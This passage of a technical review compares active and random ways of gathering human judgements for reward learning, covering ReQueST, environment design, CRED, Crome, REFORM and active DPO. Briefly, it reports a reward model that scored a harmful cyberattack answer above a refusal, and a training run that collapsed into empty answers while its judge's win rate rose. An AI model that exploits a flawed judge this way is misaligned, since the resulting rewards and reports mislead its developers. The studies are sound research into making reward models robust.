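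The gap is so large because Reddy and colleagues put the trap where an agent starting in the lower left would rarely go, so the baselines had almost no chance to collect a label there. ReQueST, with its realism setting switched off, could request a label for any point on the map. The result shows that a system can learn about a danger without visiting it, which matters when visits are harmful or expensive. It does not show how many fewer judgements ReQueST would need than a baseline that sometimes reached the trap.

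The digit-recognition experiment was uneven in a similar way. The baseline could show the user only images of 5 to 9, while the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST's generator had trained on unlabeled images of all ten digits, so it could also produce 0 to 4. A developer whose passive data lacks some situation would not usually have a generator trained on that situation.

The users in all three tasks were simulated and labelled each step using a known true reward. They did not tire, and strange or blurred images did not confuse them as they might a person. Reddy and colleagues describe these as ideal assumptions.

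When the training and test conditions were made the same in navigation and digit recognition, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. The baselines could then encounter the test conditions during training, and labels on real trajectories were at least as useful as labels on imagined ones. ReQueST did beat the baselines in the car-racing game, where the conditions matched from the start. The baselines could have driven off the road there but rarely did, so they collected few examples of unsafe driving.

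### Separating access from choice

Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with random draws from its own generator, which gave both methods the same access. In navigation, the random queries could now cover points anywhere on the map, including the trap. ReQueST still learned faster in navigation and digit recognition, but its advantage was now a matter of speed. Most of the contrast between never reaching the goal and never entering the trap therefore came from the difference in access. This comparison used a slightly different measure, the reward model's accuracy across the map rather than the agent's success.

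In car racing, sampling at random from the generator produced random steering, which rarely leads to informative scenarios. ReQueST did significantly better than this baseline, so choosing which scenarios to propose mattered more in this task.

The split between access and selection also depends on how often the generator produces narrow gaps. When half of its scenes are narrow gaps, access contributes the factor of 500 calculated earlier, and a perfect selection rule can only double that. When only 1% are, access contributes a factor of 10 and perfect selection a further factor of 100. A selection rule therefore helps most when the generator can produce the informative situation but rarely does.

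Active Inverse Reward Design selects questions but keeps the training environment fixed. A simulated designer answers 20 questions about which of a few reward functions leads to the best behaviour in that environment. Mindermann and colleagues then measured regret in 100 new environments. The tasks were choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The selected questions led to substantially lower regret than random ones. The advantage grew over time, probably because a random question rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains.

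The questions worked partly because they covered second-best behaviour. Asking a designer for the best reward reveals only what is best in the training environment. After as few as five questions, having the designer choose from small sets of rewards led to lower regret than repeatedly asking for the best one. For example, Alice might have to choose between a reward that leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight and one that leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight. She wants neither, but her answer shows how much she minds flying overnight. Without access to other environments, though, the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing environments to fix this.

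Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up that idea for demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching an expert perform a task. Their system chooses the environment in which the expert performs it next, using expected regret instead of information gain:

$$\max_{T} \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

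For each environment $T$, the formula finds the plan $\pi$ with the smallest average loss compared with the best plan for each reward $R$ that is still plausible. The system then picks the environment where this smallest loss is largest. In ordinary traffic the loss is zero, because one path is best under all three pairs of weights. In the narrow gap, giving the cyclist more room loses one unit under the weights 1 and 3 and nothing under the other two pairs, so the average loss is a third of a unit. Unlike information gain, this rule ignores uncertainty that would never change what the car does.

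In a maze with three goals and several patches of lava, the system could add or move obstacles. After three rounds, with two demonstrations in each, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Three rounds in one fixed maze, or in mazes with randomly placed obstacles, did not reveal all the goals. The expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner found the others only when obstacles blocked the way.

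The researchers also varied a larger maze and the bodies and gravity of three simulated robots. Every method received 50 demonstrations, and the scores below come from test environments where no demonstrations were collected. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. The last two columns show the differences between neighbouring scores, with standard errors calculated as if the runs were independent.

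| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments | Gain from access | Gain from choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze | 52 | 53 | 71 | 1 ± 14 | 18 ± 12 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 | 22 ± 6 | −4 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 | 24 ± 13 | −5 ± 17 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 | 9 ± 9 | 16 ± 13 |

Access to several environments added 14 points on average, and choosing among them added 6. Only the gain from access in Hopper exceeds two standard errors, so the table is weak evidence about any single task. It does suggest that a developer who has been collecting demonstrations in one environment should try several, even at random, before working on a selection rule.

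### When choice matters

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, controlled how much the available environments differed. They created sets of ten small random environments and collected 100 simulated demonstrations in each of three ways: all in one environment, in each environment in turn, or in whichever environment was expected to give the most information. The table shows the worst regret across 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how much of the improvement from the second column to the fourth came from choosing environments rather than using each in turn.

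| Training set | One environment | Each in turn | Chosen | Share due to choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten about equally different from one another | 18.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2% |
| Some similar, some very different | 24.4 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 59% |

Taking turns already covered what there was to learn when the ten environments were about equally different, but it wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates when there were some. In a further set of ten equivalent environments, all the methods performed similarly because every environment revealed the same information. The regret rule from Environment Design scored 3.3 in the first row, slightly worse than taking turns, and 16.5 in the second, clearly better than taking turns.

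The largest saving came from a set of 100 mazes. Choosing the maze for each demonstration achieved the same regret with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. A more cautious version, which spent the first third of its budget cycling through the mazes, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Villin and colleagues can prove guarantees only for the cautious version, so the only evidence for the fivefold saving is the experiment.

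Their theory explains the pattern. If only one environment in a set is informative, the regret bound for taking turns among them grows with the number of environments. With active choice, the bound grows with the number of independent reward weights that the set can reveal. Active choice therefore helps most when the set is large and the reward is simple. The bound for a new environment has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. Only a different set of environments can reduce this term, because more demonstrations or better choices within the same set would still not reveal those parts.

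The maze experiments also show that results can depend heavily on the simulated expert. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise random mazes because some are impossible to solve and so provide no information. Villin and colleagues' rule often selected unsolvable mazes because their simulated expert wanders at random when it cannot reach any goal, which reveals that the open squares are all worth the same. A person in a sealed maze might stop, or try the same wall repeatedly, and a system that expected random wandering would draw the wrong conclusion.

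### Successors with real people

Few studies in this area have involved real people. He and Dragan used 14 experts, a 3D version of ReQueST used human contractors, and one recent robotics project recruited 25 participants. Villin and colleagues used simulated experts. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) derived an information-gain rule for requesting whole demonstrations instead of single actions, and tested it in grid worlds.

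The recent project began with *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025). Its system, CRED, samples varied reward weights from its current belief, plans the best path under each, and looks for the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search changes the environment to make the best pair more informative, for example by turning a grass path into gravel. The first tests used simulated preferences on grids and street maps, and assumed the robot already had the right list of features.

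In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) then ran the study with people. In one task a robot arm moved across a cluttered table, and in the other a delivery robot crossed a street network. Participants made six comparisons per task. The researchers measured the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one across many combinations of feature values, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Chosen environments and planned paths | Random environments and random paths | Unchanged environment, paths from the current reward |
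|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

These figures are medians. All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random environments on the table task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to make.

In the study with people, each baseline differs from CRED in both its environments and its paths, so the study cannot separate the benefit of a better environment from that of a better pair of paths. Simulations in the same paper come closer to separating them. When CRED kept its planned paths but used random environments, its accuracy fell or it learned more slowly in all three domains tested, so choosing the environment did contribute.

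The researchers told participants which preferences to teach: keep the arm away from electronics, and keep the delivery robot off asphalt. They could therefore score the learned reward against a known answer. People who are working out their own preferences may answer less consistently, in which case six comparisons would reveal less about what they want. A correlation across feature combinations also does not measure regret, because an error in the weights adds no regret on routes where it does not change the robot's path.

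In the simulated delivery task, CRED beat every randomised baseline except random paths in random environments. Random paths need not reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of feature values, and the simulated users could judge any of them. CRED significantly outperformed this baseline with human participants, who found the random paths harder to interpret. The participants also answered fewer questions than the simulated users, which may explain part of the change. Still, some of a selection method's advantage with simulated users may come from questions that people cannot easily answer.

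Neither He and Dragan nor Tung and colleagues had people judge recordings of ordinary use for comparison. Their studies with people support choosing environments over drawing them at random from a generator, but do not measure any advantage over passive data.

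## Testing the gain against random sampling in language models

Researchers can compare proposed scenarios with random sampling more easily in language models than in robotics, because each scenario is only a prompt with two answers. Papers use "active" both for constructing new answers, for example by rewriting one to change a single quality, and for picking pairs to judge from existing answers, as Shin and colleagues do with recorded robot motions. In the terms used for driving and navigation, construction adds access to contrasts that the existing answers lack, while picking adds choice among the contrasts they already contain. The evidence from language models favours construction, although language models rather than people determined the labels of the constructed pairs.

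### Constructing pairs that isolate one quality

When the more accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that constructs pairs to separate such features:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance.
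2. It rewrites existing answers along one quality at a time, improving an answer that people would reject or spoiling one they would choose. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, and the instruction to improve or spoil determines the label.
3. The method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

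The rewrites in step 2 are counterfactual examples, but imperfect ones, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The tied pairs correct for this. If two answers about tax appear under a question about baking bread, neither is any use, so the longer one should not score higher. For a tied pair whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, training minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

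which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. Reward models trained without any tied pairs did worse on both of the paper's main benchmarks.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs by recombining answers to different questions. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench contains answer pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench alters such pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding typos.

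| Training data | Held-out pairs like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Original pairs plus RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Original pairs plus Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome helped only where the test differed from the training data, and it slightly reduced accuracy on familiar pairs. The RewardBench averages varied by less than a point across three training runs, so the 5.3-point lead over RRM is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead depends on the design of the reward model. The models in the table take both answers as input together. When the reward model scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the lead fell to 2.0 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

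Crome's benefit was less consistent in use. When the reward models were used to select the best of 32 answers to general prompts, GPT-4 rated Crome's selection higher in 45% of cases and RRM's higher in 22%. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 41.7% with RRM, a small difference given Crome's 12-point lead on RewardBench's safety questions.

This comparison used no human judgements. Srivastava and colleagues describe the original dataset, UltraFeedback, as human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied its ratings. The final training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 pairs, so a developer who wanted people to check the labels would need around 150,000 extra judgements. RRM's training set was similar in size, which makes RRM the fairer baseline. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini as the generator, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3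 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the generator's knowledge, but the drop suggests that this knowledge still accounts for a good part of the gain.

### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

Crome can only rewrite along the qualities on its list. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid the list by using the reward model to guide the search for answers that it misjudges. Their method, REFORM, needs a second language model that writes bad answers, which they can obtain by training on the preference data with its labels swapped. That model proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the search picks the token $y_i$ that maximises

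$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for prompt $x$ and the answer so far, $\pi^{-}$ is the model that writes bad answers, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search favours fluent text. The search should produce a bad answer with a high score. An opposite search steers a model that writes good answers towards low scores.

One such search began with a request for help with a cyberattack on a bank and produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scored that refusal at −1.2 and an answer describing how to carry out the attack at 2.1.

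REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because earlier work by Pathmanathan found that these strongly influence training. It keeps a new good answer if the reward model scores it below the original bad one, and a new bad answer if the model scores it above the original good one. It adds the corrected pairs to the data and trains a new reward model from scratch. People labelled the original pairs, but each new answer is labelled solely by which model wrote it. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked samples for harmfulness, but this can miss other faults, such as a refusal to answer a harmless question.

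On Anthropic's HH data, REFORM increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM increased it to 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang then had a language model alter the test answers in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than plain or RRM models, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. The paper shows these results only in charts. The alterations closely resemble the failures REFORM's search produced, so the test may favour REFORM.

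Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset, PKU BeaverTails. Each test used 512 pairs, too few to distinguish losses of this size from chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned an existing reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary BeaverTails pairs dropped to 51.5%, barely above guessing. This result matters more for dividing a budget, because the constructed pairs were useful only alongside the ordinary ones.

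Neither method is compared with a baseline that directly answers the budget question. For REFORM, that baseline would be a reward model trained on the original data plus another 4,253 ordinary pairs judged by people.

### Picking from what a model already writes

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of picking. It uses online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a selection rule picks pairs of them, a judge chooses the better answer in each pair, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. An answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability before preference training.

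The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The baseline draws pairs at random from the same kind of pool, with the same number of labels and 625 training steps.

Oh and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). The prompts came from HH's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback. The judges were all models: DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, one specialised in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5.

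The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to one from the model before preference training. The table shows the number of combinations of model, dataset and judge in which each method had the higher average win rate over three runs. It also shows the number of collapses, defined here as an average loss of more than nine percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

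| Judge | Combinations | Random ahead | Selection ahead | Collapses with random | Collapses with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the totals mainly show that selection brought no consistent gain. In the GPT-5 results, however, random pairs led in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

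Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random pairs.

Oh and colleagues identify one exception. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on the standard tests with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while its score barely changed with selected pairs. With both judges, the spread between runs was larger than the average loss, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. In an extreme case with Gemma-2B and Beaver, answers to 16 sample prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 70%.

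Selection did not prevent collapse in every setting. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed on harmlessness with random pairs but not with selected ones, while on UltraFeedback it collapsed only with selected pairs. With Skywork as judge, the UltraFeedback result was reversed. Random pairs led to six collapses and selected pairs to three, which hints that selection can stabilise training with a fallible judge, but three runs per combination are too few to establish it.

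The study covers only one selection rule and no model above seven billion parameters. The rule is also an unusual test of picking uncertain pairs, because its second stage picks the pairs the model ranks most confidently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair whose rewards differ by four units provides about one fourteenth as much information as an even one. The model learns a lot from such a pair only when the judge disagrees with its ranking.

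### A selection rule that beat random pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report consistent gains from a rule that does look for close calls. For each pair, it compares the estimated difference in reward, $\hat{m}$, with the half-width $D$ of the confidence interval around that estimate. It then picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat{m}|$$

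Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3 ± 2 and for another 0.2 ± 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the better answer is clear and the pair scores −1. The second interval includes zero and its pair scores 0.3, so the rule selects that pair to query.

In a theoretical example, each of $d$ pairs tests a different reward weight, and every weight is 1 except for one small weight $\epsilon$. A rule that only narrows the widest interval keeps selecting all the pairs and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ judgements to rank them all correctly. Zhao and Jun's rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small weight of 0.1, that is 200 judgements instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

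Zhao and Jun also prove a general guarantee, but for a more elaborate algorithm that collects its final labels by repeating every question from its main phase. They tested a practical version of this algorithm only on synthetic data.

They tested the simple rule on recorded pairs from HH. A frozen Gemma-2-2B model converted each answer to numbers, and only a linear scoring layer was trained on the labels, which arrived in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, scoring layers trained on the pairs the rule selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained using random sampling or four other selection rules. The trained layers then chose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The simple rule also led to higher scores on average, although some confidence intervals included zero. The sizes of the gains appear only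 in graphs.

| | Oh and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to pick from | New answers from the model in training | A fixed set of recorded pairs |
| Pairs the rule favours | Unpredictable prompts, then confident rankings | Close calls with uncertain estimates |
| What learns | The language model | A linear scoring layer |
| Who labelled the pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 | People, in an existing dataset |
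| Main measure | Win rate and standard tests | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Runs | 3 | 50 |
| Time spent on selection | 20 times longer per cycle | Not reported |

The two results are compatible because the studies differ in almost everything that could matter. Running Zhao and Jun's rule in Oh and colleagues' set-up would show whether the selection rule explains the difference in results.

Accuracy may also make a rule that favours close calls look better than it is, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, even though confusing two answers whose true rewards differ by 0.1 adds only 0.1 to regret. The best-of-eight test is closer to regret, and the advantage was less certain on that test.

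### Why picking can fail

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative when a capable model writes varied answers. A selection rule then improves little on random sampling, as when two features are only moderately correlated.

Their other explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, so preference training mainly adjusts its style and almost any broad sample is enough. Both explanations are plausible but untested. An experiment could restrict the variety of the candidate answers and check whether selection then helps more.

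Picking close calls can also waste judgements by repeatedly testing the same combination of features. In Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, 40 of the 100 pairs were close calls that all depended on one combination. A common rule, which picks the pair the current model rates as closest, concentrated on those 40. It left many of the easy pairs uncertain and did much worse than random sampling.

Selected data may also suit only the model that selected it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this on the text classifiers of the time in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. Selection beat random sampling in 60.9% of their comparisons when the same model chose the examples and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when a different model learned from them. For instance, one neural network classified 67.2% of film-review sentences correctly after training on random examples, but 65.1%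 after training on the same number chosen by an older type of classifier. Selection worked more reliably for finding names in text, including when the data passed to a different model.

These classifiers are long obsolete, but the practical problem remains because developers often keep human judgements longer than they keep a model. REFORM's examples may become less useful in the same way, since a later reward model may not make the mistakes the search found.

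Lowell and colleagues found that at least one selection rule beat random sampling in three quarters of their combinations of classifier, dataset and sample size, but the winning rule varied. A developer has to choose a rule beforehand, and checking whether it works requires a random sample for comparison, which uses up some of the judgements that selection was meant to save.

### What theory says about chosen examples

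Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, proved a limit on the benefit of constructing examples. If a learner must, with probability $1 - \delta$, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of future cases, whatever distribution those cases come from, then choosing examples cannot reduce the number of random examples it needs in the worst case. Freund, Shamir and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, explain that constructed examples give the learner the right answers but, unlike random examples, don't show which cases will come up later.

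For example, a learner might have to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1 by asking whether particular numbers lie above it. Asking about the midpoint halves the remaining range each time. But however many questions the learner asks, it still has to guess within the range that remains, and future cases could all fall there. Only random examples would reveal that the cases cluster in that range.

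The theorem leaves several ways for chosen examples to help. One is that real cases may not cluster so unhelpfully. When the distribution is smooth, Eisenberg and Rivest show that random examples alone still require at least

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

judgements, while adding chosen ones reduces the total to a number that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,500 random examples. If the numbers in the guessing game are evenly spread, nine midpoint questions are enough.

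A developer may also already have plenty of unjudged records, which reveal the distribution without any human judgement. Freund and colleagues analyse a learner that reads a random stream of cases. For each case, it draws two rules at random from those that fit all the answers so far, and asks for a judgement only if the two disagree. If the answers are perfectly consistent and their other conditions hold, the error falls exponentially with the number of judgements, but people do not give perfectly consistent answers.

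The theorem also measures error only by how often mistakes occur, not by how severe they are. A car that mishandled every narrow gap would meet a target of 1% error, because the gaps make up 0.1% of situations. A developer who cares about severity can still have good reason to construct narrow-gap scenarios. The theorem doesn't account for computing time either. Eisenberg (1992) notes in a report with the same title that chosen examples have made it possible to learn some kinds of rule that are too difficult to learn from random ones.

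Freund and colleagues warn that high information gain does not guarantee low error. If a learner plays two guessing games at once, each supplying half of the future cases, and asks only about the first, it gains a full bit of information from every answer, but its overall error never falls below the level set by the second. A selection rule for rewards could similarly keep refining one weight while another, equally important one stayed unknown.

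### Checks for a fair comparison

Both methods should use the same number of judgements from the same judges, including any used to start or test the selection rule. If one method adds constructed pairs, the other should add as many ordinary ones. A different judge should then score the results, since Gemma-2B's empty answers kept winning when scored by the reward model that had trained it.

The random baseline should draw from the same candidates as the selection rule. For Crome, this would mean comparing its filtered pairs with a random sample of the same size from the pairs it generated before filtering. A separate comparison between generated and ordinary pairs would measure the benefit of generating pairs.

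Each method needs several runs that differ only in their random seed. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, three runs have a 73% chance of showing no collapse, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Measuring small gains also takes repeated runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, each method needs about 18 runs for a two-point difference to equal two standard errors.

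The total cost should also include selection. If selection reduces the number of judgements by a fraction $s$, it saves money only if it costs less per judgement than $s/(1-s)$ times the price of a judgement. For a 20% reduction, that limit is a quarter of the price. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 14 cents, assuming the processor costs 3 dollars per hour. That is little compared with the cost of an expert's time, but it could easily exceed the price of labels from a small reward model.

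## Costing human judgement of artificial scenarios

The unrecognisable handwriting that Settles mentions comes from Kevin Lang and Eric Baum's attempt, reported in 1992, to teach a program to recognise handwritten digits. Baum had devised an algorithm that trains a small neural network partly by requesting labels for inputs it constructs itself. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, he and Lang had reported that it could learn functions far more complicated than those its theory covered. A formula supplied the labels in those tests, but people had to supply them in the digit experiment, which failed.

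According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the problem was that the algorithm typically asked about an image midway between two digits, such as a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled these images very inconsistently. Psychologists see the same inconsistency when they ask people exactly where a concept's boundary lies.

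The algorithm asked about the middle because each midpoint question halves the remaining range, as in the guessing game described earlier. This would also work between a 5 and a 7 if somebody could answer reliably. But a blur between the two may have no right answer, and after a wrong answer early in the search, every later question is about the wrong half.

Some constructed questions are less confusing. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis*, a person labelled the sentiment of constructed text, and constructing questions could outperform other ways of choosing them for the same annotation time. A constructed sentence can still be readable, unlike the average of two digit images, which usually doesn't look like a digit.

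### Questions that people can answer

Reward learning can also drift towards scenarios that people can't judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical household robot that knows only that its owner wants it to reach for plates at between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot shows the owner one reach at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1, and asks which is better. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the owner can't see the difference between the two reaches.

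They trace the problem to a popular selection rule called volume removal. For a question with two possible answers, the rule looks for the smallest value of

$$\bar{P}(A)^2 + \bar{P}(B)^2$$

where $\bar{P}(A)$ is the probability that the person chooses $A$, averaged over all the reward weights that are still plausible. The sum is smallest when the two answers look equally likely. Two identical options meet that condition perfectly, so the rule gives its best possible score to a question that reveals nothing. In practice the search usually settles on some other question before it finds an identical pair, which is why the rule has often worked.

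Their alternative is expected information gain, the rule that He and Dragan use to choose driving environments. In terms of the answer $q$, it is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights $w$, which is the person's own:

$$H[q] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[q \mid w]\big]$$

Suppose the system assigns a probability of one half to the weights on cyclist and parked-car clearance being 3 and 1, and one half to their being 1 and 3. Its queries can present paths through the narrow gap that differ by small or large amounts.

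| Difference between the two paths | Probability of choosing more room for the cyclist, under each pair of weights | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Trades 5 centimetres | 0.525, 0.475 | 1 bit | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Trades 1 metre | 0.88, 0.12 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

All three questions score the same on volume removal, because the average probability is one half in each. The last question scores about 260 times as high as the second on information gain.

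Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose from 1 to 7. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), though the paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart. The information-gain rule also produced significantly fewer pairs that participants could not tell apart in driving and tossing, but not with the real arm. Participants preferred the driving and tossing behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

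The study's baseline was a rule that chose unusually confusing questions. In simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random. The study therefore supports using information gain to avoid hard questions, but gives little reason to expect its questions to be easier than ordinary ones.

The second term also depends on an assumed model of how people make mistakes, which Bıyık and colleagues name as a limitation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a question is hard only when the two rewards are close. The formula ignores other sources of difficulty, such as poor rendering or an odd camera angle. If Lang and Baum had used information gain but assumed that people always label digits correctly, the second term would have been zero for every image, and the rule would still have picked the blur.

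### Letting people decline, and charging for their time

One remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, people choose this option more often when the difference in reward is small relative to a threshold. With a threshold of one unit and a true difference of two units, 5% of answers are wrong instead of 12%, and 22% are "about equal". In the example above, the average answer to the one-metre question would then provide 0.52 bits of information instead of 0.47. The extra option sped up learning in their simulations, and in three of four tasks some of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves.

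People may also decline to answer because they have not yet formed a view. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyses judges who abstain on difficult questions until they have seen enough of them to decide. Learning is still possible, but it takes extra queries, and how many depends on when the judge decides. Someone who has never considered how to divide a narrow gap may need several examples before their answers are useful, and the budget should allow for those.

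A selection rule can account for time directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when the best remaining question's gain is smaller than its penalty. They prove that stopping there is optimal, because under their assumptions later questions cannot be expected to reveal more than the best one available now. The developer has to decide how much of a person's time one bit is worth. At five minutes per bit, a 30-second judgement carries a penalty of 0.1 bits. With the three pairs of weights used earlier, a first question that trades half a metre in the gap had an information gain of 0.11 bits, so it is just worth asking.

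In a user study that Bıyık and colleagues reported in 2020, several participants complained about the roughly 45 seconds it took to generate each question. With that wait added to a 30-second judgement, a question must be worth more than 0.25 bits to justify asking it. The half-metre question no longer qualifies, but the one-metre question, worth 0.32 bits, still does. A developer can avoid the wait by preparing questions in batches, but then cannot use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions.

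### Efficient questions and noisier answers

Survey researchers have long faced the same trade-off. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between invented products or policies with different attributes, such as price and quality, and researchers infer how much weight people give each attribute. A statistically efficient set of questions would yield precise estimates of these weights if people answered every question equally reliably.

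In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) ran 44 experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of attributes and how far the options differed on each. People answered less consistently as the designs' statistical efficiency rose, whatever the number of attributes, and the effect remained after allowing for differences in taste.

The effect on reward learning can be large. Harder questions might make answers more random, which can be modelled by multiplying every reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. When answers are close to evenly split, the information they give about the weights is proportional to $\lambda^2$. A 29% fall in $\lambda$ therefore halves the information, cancelling the advantage of a set of questions that would otherwise be twice as efficient. The same fall would raise the error rate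 from 12% to 20% on a question with a reward difference of two units, which a developer might not notice without checking.

Efficient questions can still be the better choice. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* found that the mental demands of these questions made people more likely to take shortcuts such as ignoring an attribute, especially people who could not read. The efficient design still collected more reliable information when its assumptions were sound. A simpler design that varied the attributes independently did better when the designers' initial guesses about the weights were far from the estimates.

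For the cyclist example, suppose that people judging recorded narrow gaps choose the wrong path 10% of the time, close to the 12% that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a one-metre trade-off. Suppose also that simulated gaps are harder to judge. Both error rates are invented. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and a fraction $e$ of answers are wrong at random, each answer carries

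$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \text{ bits.}$$

The last column applies the loss to the largest possible saving from proposing narrow gaps, a factor of 1,000.

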